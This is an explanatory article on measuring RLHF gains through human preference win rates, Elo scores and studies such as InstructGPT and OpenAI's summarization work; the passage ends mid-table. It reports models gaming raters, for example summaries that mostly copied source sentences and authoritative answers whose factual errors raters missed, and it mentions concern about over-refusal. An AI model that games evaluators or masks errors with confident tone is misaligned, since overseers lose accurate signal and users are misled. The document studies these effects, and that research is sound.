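# What human preference ratings measure when comparing models trained with and without human feedback

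## How models trained with and without human feedback are compared

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that build chatbots usually train these models further on people's judgements of their answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To find out whether the extra training worked, researchers show people answers from a model that had it and a model that did not, and ask which they prefer. The result is usually a single percentage. Its meaning depends on which model was used for comparison, how the researchers ran the comparison, and how they combined people's choices into one number.

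### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A base model may well have the knowledge needed for a good answer, but it continues the user's text instead of replying to it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then runs on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

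Most later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts (the requests that users type). They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces a demonstration-trained model.

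The next stage uses preference ratings. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in another set, from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.

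In the last stage, the model trained on demonstrations answers thousands of new prompts. The reward model scores each answer without human involvement, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those in its training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

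Lambert describes current assistants as trained first on demonstrations, then on human preferences, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A released assistant therefore differs from its base model in several ways, and only some of these differences come from training on preference ratings.

### What "without human feedback" can mean

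The simplest baseline is the base model without further training. It is also the weakest, because it was not trained to answer requests. A win over it reflects all the later training, including training on demonstrations.

A fairer comparison uses a base model with a prompt that gets it to answer. Researchers put a few examples of good answers before the user's request, and the model continues the pattern. How well this works depends on the effort put into the examples. At OpenAI, two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one whose answers scored highest on the reward model. In an earlier study of Reddit post summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) filled the prompt with as many good summaries as would fit. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,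 Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a similar comparison model, a base model they had trained to behave as if a prompt of sample dialogues were always in front of it.

The demonstration-trained model is the strictest of the common baselines. The feedback-trained model usually starts from it, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of the preference ratings. This baseline still contains a great deal of human judgement, because people wrote the demonstrations and other people decided what a good demonstration looks like. In the InstructGPT work, the researchers even chose the final version of the demonstration-trained model using scores from the reward model, which was itself trained on preference ratings. "With and without training on preference ratings" therefore describes the comparison more accurately than "with and without human feedback".

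Some studies compare the two models only indirectly, by comparing each with the same third model. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for business use, raters compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with versions of the model from before and after a final phase of training aimed at style and human preferences. On general prompts, the earlier version won against GPT-4o 43.2% of the time and the later one 50.4%.

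### One comparison, step by step

Researchers begin by choosing prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took requests that customers had sent to OpenAI, and tested only on requests from customers who were not in the training data. The *Command A* team had raters write new prompts and kept about 800 of the harder ones: 350 general, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website of the same name where visitors type whatever they like. These prompt distributions differ, so the same two models can get a different result on each.

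Both models then answer every prompt, and the settings that control how they choose words can affect the result. Bai and colleagues turned off a filter on unlikely words because raters preferred their feedback-trained models' answers without it. The models' scores were then closer together than in the group's earlier tests. The researchers said the filter was the main difference between the tests, but that a change in the raters might also have contributed.

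Next the researchers hide which model wrote which answer and shuffle the order, so that no model gains votes from having a familiar name or from always appearing first. Chatbot Arena reveals the names only after the visitor has voted, and its operators filter out conversations that contain a model or company name.

The rater then judges the answers in one of two formats. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better answer, and may also be allowed to call a tie or use grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". In absolute scoring, the rater scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 7. On such a scale, Stiennon and colleagues defined 1 as a terrible summary, 4 as an okay summary that could be much improved, and 7 as a summary that leaves little to improve.

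Pairwise choices and absolute scores have opposite weaknesses. Chiang and colleagues used pairwise choices because thousands of strangers will not share a marking standard, and choosing between two answers does not require one. But a choice doesn't show whether either answer is good, which is why Chatbot Arena has a button for "both are bad" as well as one for a tie. An absolute score does measure quality, but one rater's 5 may be another's 4. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, points out that the number of grades and the presence of a tie option also change the data. The *Command A* team had raters score each answer from 1 to 5, with the option to label common faults, before choosing between the two. The two formats sometimes give conflicting results for the same answers.

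### Win rate and its margin of error

The simplest way to add up pairwise choices is the win rate, the number of wins divided by the number of comparisons. Ties need a rule. *Command A* counts each as half a win:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons, ties 40 and loses 20. Its win rate is 60% if researchers count each tie as half a win, and 67% if they drop the ties. Ties are common enough for this choice to matter. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that about 20% of 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons were ties.

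A win rate from a sample of prompts also needs a margin of error. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. For a win rate p from n comparisons, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model wins 85 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 77% to 91%. If it wins 340 of 400, the win rate is the same but the interval narrows to 81% to 88%, because quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the interval's width.

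The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If every rater favors long answers, more comparisons will narrow the interval without removing that bias. The formula also treats each comparison as independent, which is doubtful when one rater supplies hundreds of them. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT work had a single rater because of cost.

### Bradley-Terry and Elo scores

Win rates become awkward when there are many models, since each one belongs to a particular pair. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every language model a positive strength and takes the chance that A beats B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e to the power of a score s, the rule becomes

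P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two models have equal scores, the chance that raters prefer model A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score rises above the other's. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so analysts can set one model's score to zero and measure the rest relative to it. They then look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Reward models use the same formula but score individual answers instead of models.

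Many researchers report the result in Elo points, the scale used in chess ratings. A win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, and one unit of s is about 174 points. For example, InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of about 301 points, since 0.85 / 0.15 is 5.67, whose logarithm is 0.753. Its 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3 corresponds to about 156 points. Each percentage point corresponds to more Elo points as the win rate approaches 100%. A margin of three percentage points either side of 85% gives a range from 263 to 346 points.

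Scores on one scale can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If InstructGPT leads plain GPT-3 by 301 points and prompted GPT-3 by 156, then prompted GPT-3 should lead plain GPT-3 by 145, which means a win rate of about 70%.

Predictions from the Bradley-Terry formula can be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks. InstructGPT beat the demonstration-trained baseline 73.4% of the time, and the FLAN model beat it 29.8% of the time. From these two figures, the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time. In the direct comparison, InstructGPT won 78% of the time, plus or minus four points. An Elo score summarizes many comparisons and is accurate to the extent that the formula fits them.

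### How often, and by how much

All these figures are based on how often raters prefer a model, not on how much better they find its answers. We can imagine two models, each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts, and a way to measure the true difference in value on every prompt.

| | On 85 prompts | On 15 prompts | Win rate | Elo lead | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 point better | 10 points worse | 85% | 301 | −0.65 |
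| Model Y | 10 points better | 1 point worse | 85% | 301 | +8.35 |

Suppose models X and Y have the same win rate against a baseline. X is slightly more pleasant than the baseline most of the time but badly wrong the rest of the time, while Y is far better most of the time and slightly worse the rest of the time. A user would be better off keeping the baseline than switching to X, even though X's win rate is the same as Y's.

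*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses an example with three prompts to show that the model with more wins can be worse overall. One model wins two of the prompts on small matters of style, while the other wins the third by avoiding a dangerous medical error. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only better-or-worse choices can always find the model people would most want. The proof relies on a case in which the choices don't determine which model is best. For example, two people might make the same choice on every prompt but care about different prompts. Their data are identical, so any method must give both the same model, which can be the wrong one for one of them.

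A Bradley-Terry score is a matter of degree, but it is based on how consistently people choose one answer over another, not on how much better the answer is. As Whitfill and Slocum observe, nearly everyone will pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Both preference rates are near 100%, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

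By contrast, *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that a form of win rate is the only measure that suits this kind of training, because the data consist of pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one. The two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Whitfill and Slocum object to the labels themselves, and win rate may well be the right way to use better-or-worse labels when nothing else is available.

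Researchers often ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to another, then discard much of that information. Bai and colleagues collected it, left out the weakest preferences, and gave the rest equal weight in training. The *Command A* team merged "slightly better" with "much better" after finding that the finer scale did not change the ranking of models. This finding is only somewhat reassuring, because "much better" is the highest grade for both a livelier answer and a correction that could save a life.

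Whitfill and Slocum tried an open-ended scale instead. They asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The raters estimated that the question added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per item. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with an average squared error about 56% lower than that of a model trained on plain choices, so the amounts were not just noise. However, the payments were hypothetical, and five raters are a small sample for estimating how much a better answer is worth.

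People can disagree about what has improved when a study reports a result such as "raters preferred the feedback-trained model 85% of the time". One view is that the ratings show a real gain in doing what users ask. Another is that they mostly reflect length, tone and format. A more cautious view is that they record how particular people answered a particular question, and that any wider claim needs separate evidence. These views differ on whether the human feedback caused the gain, whether raters favor correct answers, whether the gain extends to other tasks, and whether people are better served by the model they prefer.

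## The view that ratings show a real improvement

The simplest explanation for a feedback-trained model's high win rate is that it has become better at what people ask it to do. Training on preference ratings gives the model a target closer to what users want than predicting text does. If raters in a blind comparison keep choosing the feedback-trained model's answers, they probably find those answers more useful.

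Most of the evidence for this view comes from two experiments that OpenAI published in 2020 and 2022. The models are obsolete, but the designs are still worth studying because the researchers anticipated many obvious objections and ran tests to answer them.

### Summarizing Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues chose summarization partly because it is hard to score automatically. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, compares a summary's wording with that of a human-written reference summary. When both summaries in a pair came from a model trained on demonstrations, the one raters preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on feedback, ROUGE scores predicted raters' preferences no better than chance.

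Training a model to imitate human summaries penalizes any departure from the example, and it cannot count an invented fact as a worse mistake than a different synonym. The model also learns to imitate the bad summaries in its data. Stiennon and colleagues wanted instead to train for summary quality as people judged it.

In an earlier attempt by some of the same researchers, raters thought the model's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The 2020 team therefore gave new raters paid training, explained their own choices on practice examples, answered questions in a shared chat room, and let the weakest raters go. Raters also had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post, because a summary that seems clear to someone who has read the post may confuse someone who hasn't. Raters ended up agreeing with the researchers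 about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

The posts came from a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers filtered these down to 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would affect the comparison less. They trained models to imitate these summaries, then trained some of the models further on preference ratings. In total, they collected nearly 65,000 comparisons.

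In the main test, raters chose between a model's summary of a post and the one by the post's author. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a demonstration-trained model ten times its size. They preferred those of a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for the length of its summaries.

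A choice between two summaries doesn't reveal what was better about the winner. The researchers therefore had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities:

- **Coverage:** how much of the important information in the post the summary includes.
- **Accuracy:** whether the statements in the summary are also in the post.
- **Coherence:** how easy the summary is to read on its own.
- **Overall quality:** how well the summary represents the post, all things considered.

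Raters could give a summary at most 5 for accuracy if it contained anything, however small, that was not in the post. The feedback-trained models beat the demonstration-trained ones on all four qualities. For overall quality, raters gave the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model full marks on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the demonstration-trained model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

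The largest gain was in coverage. If raters had only been responding to smoother prose, we would expect the gain to be mostly in coherence, where all the models already scored well. In one example of better coverage, a 20-year-old man asks for advice before a date with someone he met at a festival. The demonstration-trained model's summary mentions the date, the beach and his question about what to bring. The feedback-trained model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that it is tomorrow, that they are cycling there, and that he is nervous and excited. It also ends with an unnecessary "Thanks!"

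Copying can't explain the larger feedback-trained model's higher scores, although raters might reward it because a summary made of the post's own phrases is hard to fault. The researchers measured how many of a summary's two-word sequences also appeared in the post. The share was 46% for this model and 49% for the demonstration-trained model of the same size. The smaller feedback-trained model copied slightly more than its demonstration-trained counterpart, 53% against 49%.

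Another set of tests examined the reward model, because it passes the raters' preferences on to the language model. The researchers made good summaries inaccurate by swapping the roles of the people in them. The larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. A reward model that had learned only to recognize polished writing would struggle with this test, since both versions read equally well. Raters also made small edits to improve summaries. The reward model preferred the edited version 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84%.

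### From Reddit to the news

If the models had learned only what raters liked in Reddit summaries, the gain should shrink on other kinds of text. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, without training the models on news. Raters scored the summaries' overall quality from 1 to 7. The models in the table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Summary | Average quality | Average length in characters |
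|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-trained on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| Base model with example summaries in the prompt | 4.60 | 142 |
| Feedback-trained on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| Demonstration-trained on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Reference summary from the news site | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

On news articles, the model trained to imitate Reddit summaries scored below a base model with a few examples in its prompt. The model trained on human feedback scored well above both. It came close to a model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the model learned something general about summarizing from preference ratings.

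The bottom row shows that the reference summaries were not very good. Raters gave higher scores to the first three sentences of the article, even though copying them takes no skill. The researchers were surprised and looked through 143 cases. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Of those references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article, probably because the news sites wrote them as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. Nearly matching the references is therefore a modest achievement on this dataset, and the comparison with the other models is more informative.

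The two kinds of training also got unequal resources. Raters spent thousands of hours on the preference data, while the demonstration-trained model learned from existing summaries by Reddit users. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair comparison would have required raters to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which the team could not afford. The experiment shows that training on preference ratings improved the summaries, but it doesn't show that collecting those ratings was the best use of the raters' time.

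### InstructGPT

Summarizing is a single task, and a rater can check a summary against the original. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to requests that OpenAI's customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. They asked for stories, advertisements, ideas, advice, translations and answers to questions. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests.

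Testing only on new customers was useful because customers often reuse a template with small changes, so a random split could have put near-copies of the training prompts into the test set. The researchers also limited each customer to about 200 prompts, and the 3,196 test prompts averaged fewer than two per customer, so no single customer could have much influence on the result.

The raters compared four kinds of model. From worst to best, they were plain GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, the demonstration-trained model, and the feedback-trained models. In direct comparisons between models with 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time (±4 points). These margins are 95% confidence intervals, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either result.

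*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, gives an example that helps explain the size of the gap. The prompt is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responds with similar requests, such as to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT responds that people went to the moon, took pictures, and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see. Wins over replies that don't attempt the task count towards the 85%, so the 71% against prompted GPT-3 is a better guide to how much the answers themselves improved.

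The result that drew the most attention was that raters preferred the outputs of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The smaller model could not have contained more knowledge than one over 100 times larger, but it was better at using its knowledge to follow the prompt. OpenAI likewise describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. For the largest model, this extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers, using versions trained on the same human data by a slightly different method.

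At the last step, raters preferred InstructGPT to the demonstration-trained model in 73% of comparisons. Another group, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), later found a gain at the same step in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, but its size depended heavily on the type of prompt. They trained models based on Meta's LLaMA and had people compare them before and after training on preferences. On English prompts testing harmlessness, raters preferred the feedback-trained model 62% of the time and the demonstration-trained model 5% of the time. On prompts testing helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. If the remaining comparisons were ties and each tie counts as half a win, the feedback-trained model's win rates are about 79% for harmlessness and 57% for helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues describe the gain in helpfulness as slight.

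### Were the prompts or the raters biased towards InstructGPT?

Most of the test prompts came from people who were using an early version of InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations. They had learned to phrase their requests as instructions, which favors InstructGPT over GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These prompts often set up a pattern for the model to continue. For example, one lists two names for baby boys, Alfred and Theo, and leaves the third place blank. Raters still preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin, although the larger versions did slightly worse than on the other prompts. This is a strong answer to the objection that the prompts favored InstructGPT, because the people who wrote the second set knew how to get good results from GPT-3.

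The raters were another possible source of bias. The 40 or so contractors who produced the training data also did the main evaluation. If they all liked a certain kind of opening sentence, the model could have learned to write it, and they would have rewarded it again in the evaluation. To check this, the researchers hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters.

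The held-out raters had not taken the screening test that the original raters had to pass. That test measured, among other things, how often applicants agreed with the researchers on which answers were better and which content was sensitive. If the preference for InstructGPT had depended on choosing raters who thought like the researchers, it should have been weaker among the held-out raters, but it wasn't. This rules out the personal tastes of the 40 original raters as the explanation. It doesn't show whether a very different group would agree, because both groups came from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and both were doing paid work for OpenAI.

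The researchers also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of new raters. They divided their original raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters in the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when the raters were new. Most of what they had learned was therefore common to the raters, but the drop of 2.8 points exceeds the margins of error, which were under one point, so some of it was specific to the groups they had trained on. All five groups had passed the same screening test, so the drop might be larger for people from outside the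 project.

### What raters found when they checked specific faults

Raters may not be able to say why they prefer an answer, so Ouyang and colleagues asked them to check each answer for particular faults as well as score its overall quality. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT more often followed explicit limits in the prompt, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. A paragraph limit is an especially useful test because anyone can count the paragraphs. InstructGPT was also less likely to miss the point of the request altogether, and its answers were more often suitable for a customer assistant.

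In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, the answer should use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This supports the view that raters were responding to a real improvement, since sticking to the source is part of doing the task properly.

The comparison looks different with the demonstration-trained model included. OpenAI published these figures, which combine models of different sizes and give a slightly lower rate for InstructGPT than the paper does:

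| | GPT-3 | Demonstration-trained model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up information on closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The demonstration-trained model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT. The improvement over GPT-3 on this measure therefore came from the demonstrations, and training on preference ratings reversed part of it. Raters still preferred InstructGPT overall. One reason may be that closed-domain tasks made up only about 12% of the test prompts, so even a large difference on them would have little effect on the overall win rate. The demonstration-trained model may also have made fewer things up because it wrote shorter answers. The example answers that contractors wrote for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens.

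The figures for suitability are more favorable to preference training, but the last step added only about two percentage points. The researchers found no significant difference from GPT-3 on several other faults. Sexual content, violent content and insults to protected groups were rare in both models' answers.

The same raters filled in the checklist and ranked the answers, so the two kinds of evidence are not fully independent. A rater who likes an answer may be more lenient when judging whether it suits a customer assistant. This bias is less of a concern when raters check whether an answer kept to a paragraph limit, and it hardly explains why the preferred model scored worse than the demonstration-trained one on made-up information.

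### Why the rating instructions changed

During training, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about".

The two sets of priorities conflict when a user asks for something harmful. If raters had put harmlessness first during training, the model would have learned to refuse some requests, and the researchers would have had to decide which ones. That choice depends on how a customer is using the model. For example, a customer service chatbot shouldn't produce offensive text, but such text can be useful to someone building a filter for it. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse harmful requests would start to refuse innocent ones. They left these decisions for later work and trained the model to be helpful.

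For similar reasons, they stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", which required raters to speculate about how a stranger would use it. The final checklist covered things a rater could see in the answer, such as violent content.

In the final evaluation, raters were usually supposed to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. They could rank the more helpful answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, the researchers suggested asking which answer the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant.

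This change makes the result more convincing in one respect. InstructGPT was trained on ratings that put helpfulness first, but raters still preferred it when their instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so it had not simply learned the criteria used in the test. However, both sets of instructions give the same ranking whenever the more helpful answer is also the more truthful and harmless one. That is probably true of most ordinary requests, and raters marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. To find out how much the change mattered, researchers would need to have the same answers rated under both sets of instructions.

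Putting helpfulness first in training visibly affected the model. Ouyang and colleagues gave models the beginnings of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set, and used software to score the toxicity of the continuations. They ran the test without instructions, with a request for polite and respectful language, and with a request for language as biased and offensive as possible. The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters, and higher scores mean more toxic text.

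| Instruction | GPT-3 | Demonstration-trained model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3 when given no instruction, but when given one, it moved further in the requested direction than either of the other models, especially when asked for offensive language. Software produced these scores, so a rater's taste for long or friendly answers can't explain them. They are good evidence that preference training makes a model follow instructions more closely. They also show that following them more closely is not always an improvement, and the researchers called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

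The rating instructions may also have had unintended effects. The researchers suspected that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions partly because they had encouraged raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed some factors that might affect it, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode.

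### Whose preferences these are

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that training on human preferences significantly improves how language models behave on a wide range of tasks, and that it did more for their customers than making the model a hundred times larger. They were much more cautious about whose preferences the model had learned, attributing them to a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

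The paper describes how this group shaped the result. Most of the raters were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they often disagreed with one another. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room, so their preferences influenced the ratings too. Stiennon and colleagues were just as open about this in 2020. They defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments" and used raters to get more of those judgments than they could make themselves.

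OpenAI's customers had an influence through the prompts they sent. They were not typical of the people who might use a language model, let alone of everyone it might affect. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI's employees and their contacts. Customers may also want different things than the people who use their products do. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible.

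"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" explicitly does not claim that raters, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. It aimed to show that the method could fit a model to one particular group for one particular use. It says that no single model could satisfy everyone, and that one way forward might be to build models that different groups could adapt to their own values. OpenAI's announcement also said that the process did not guarantee a match with the preferences of any broader group, and called for more research on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

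The raters also had not written the prompts, and could not see what the customer was working on or ask what they meant. They skipped requests that were too unclear, and marked the intention as unclear in about 8% of the test prompts. For the rest, they judged each answer by what they thought the customer wanted. A customer with a different purpose might have chosen the other answer, and the win rate would not show it.

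## The view that ratings largely register length, tone and format

A rater can easily see that one answer is longer than another, sounds more confident or has neater headings. Checking whether its claims are true may take several minutes of searching. People who judge answers all day for pay, or a few for fun, therefore have good reason to go by what is easy to see. If they do, a model trained on their ratings will learn to write answers that look good in these ways. Similar raters will then prefer it in the final test, raising its win rate even if its answers are no more useful.

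Proponents of this view argue that visible features such as length, tone and format sway people's ratings too much, and that training on human feedback magnifies the effect. The main reply is that researchers can estimate how much of a win rate comes from length or format and subtract it.

### Summaries that copied the source

OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in their first attempt to train summarizing models on human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Raters saw four summaries of a Reddit post or news article and picked the best. The main models learned from 60,000 of these choices.

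Raters preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to those of a demonstration-trained model on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They also preferred them to the human-written reference summaries, on 96% of posts and 84% of articles. This second result worried the researchers, who examined the summaries and found that the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred the output of a program that simply copied the first three sentences to the trained model's summaries on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

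Copying has an advantage, since a copied sentence is usually true to the source. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The feedback-trained model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the demonstration-trained model, which often swapped names or ran sentences together wrongly. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so copying was an easy way for the model to satisfy them.

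Accuracy does not explain why raters preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters took a shortcut by mainly checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source, which is quick and would have let them get through more work. They concluded that the raters had not been judging the kind of quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. When picking the best of four summaries, where chance agreement would be 25%, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed less than half the time.

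The follow-up by Stiennon and colleagues partly tests this explanation, because they trained and supervised their raters much more closely. The new raters scored a news article's first three sentences above the poor reference summaries, and the gap remained after adjusting for length (an estimated 5.68 against 5.54). On Reddit posts, however, they gave copied sentences low scores, whereas the 2019 raters had preferred them to the references 97% of the time. The two studies filtered the posts differently, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that careless rating caused much of the problem on Reddit and that better supervision can fix it.

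The 2019 experiments also showed that a model can pick up a style from little data. In separate tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to choose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage from a book. When models were trained on 5,000 choices, raters preferred their continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference. Style was the goal of these tasks, but a model can presumably learn it just as easily when it is only a side effect of what raters like.

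### Which errors lower a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to find out what goes into a single overall score. They listed ten kinds of error that would make an answer worse on almost any task:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
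- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information given in the request, which they call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

The requests were to summarize news articles, write descriptions from product specifications, and answer "how to" questions. Four language models responded to them, and the researchers added human-written reference texts, for a total of 900 outputs. One group of raters marked each output for the ten errors. A different group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups prevented the list of errors from influencing the overall scores.

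The researchers then used a regression to predict the overall score from the errors:

predicted score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

In this formula, b is the score of an output without errors, each e records whether raters marked a particular error, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. The method, called lasso, sets a weight to zero if including the error does little to improve the prediction. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusal had by far the most influence, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less. The four errors with no weight were also the rarest, so the result does not mean that raters are indifferent to harmful content, for example.

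The low weight on factual errors may mean that the raters who gave overall scores didn't notice or care about them. Alternatively, the raters who marked errors may have missed many, in which case the regression would understate how much factual errors lower the overall score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters agreed with one another at 0.94 about refusals and only 0.64 about factual errors, which, unlike refusals, have to be looked up. The pay rates suggest that raters did little of this. They earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, which came to a median of over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half scoring a pair and less than three minutes checking one.

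Marking errors separately does not fully solve the problem. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer the same model wrote for a different request. Raters correctly gave these answers lower scores over 97% of the time, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, faults that do not depend on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression of an answer and then find faults to match. This weakens the case for relying on checklists like the one in the InstructGPT study, where the same people ranked the answers and marked their faults.

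Raters who used a list to check for errors before giving overall scores gave scores that followed the errors more closely than those of raters who had not seen the list. The instructions researchers give therefore affect what raters notice.

### Confident mistakes

The next experiment tested whether tone can hide mistakes. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, sound authoritative and persuasive, use simple words, or use complex language. Separate groups of raters marked errors, gave overall scores, and judged how assertive and complex the answers were. Because an instruction might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each kind of error. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

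| Hidden instruction | Marked by raters | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
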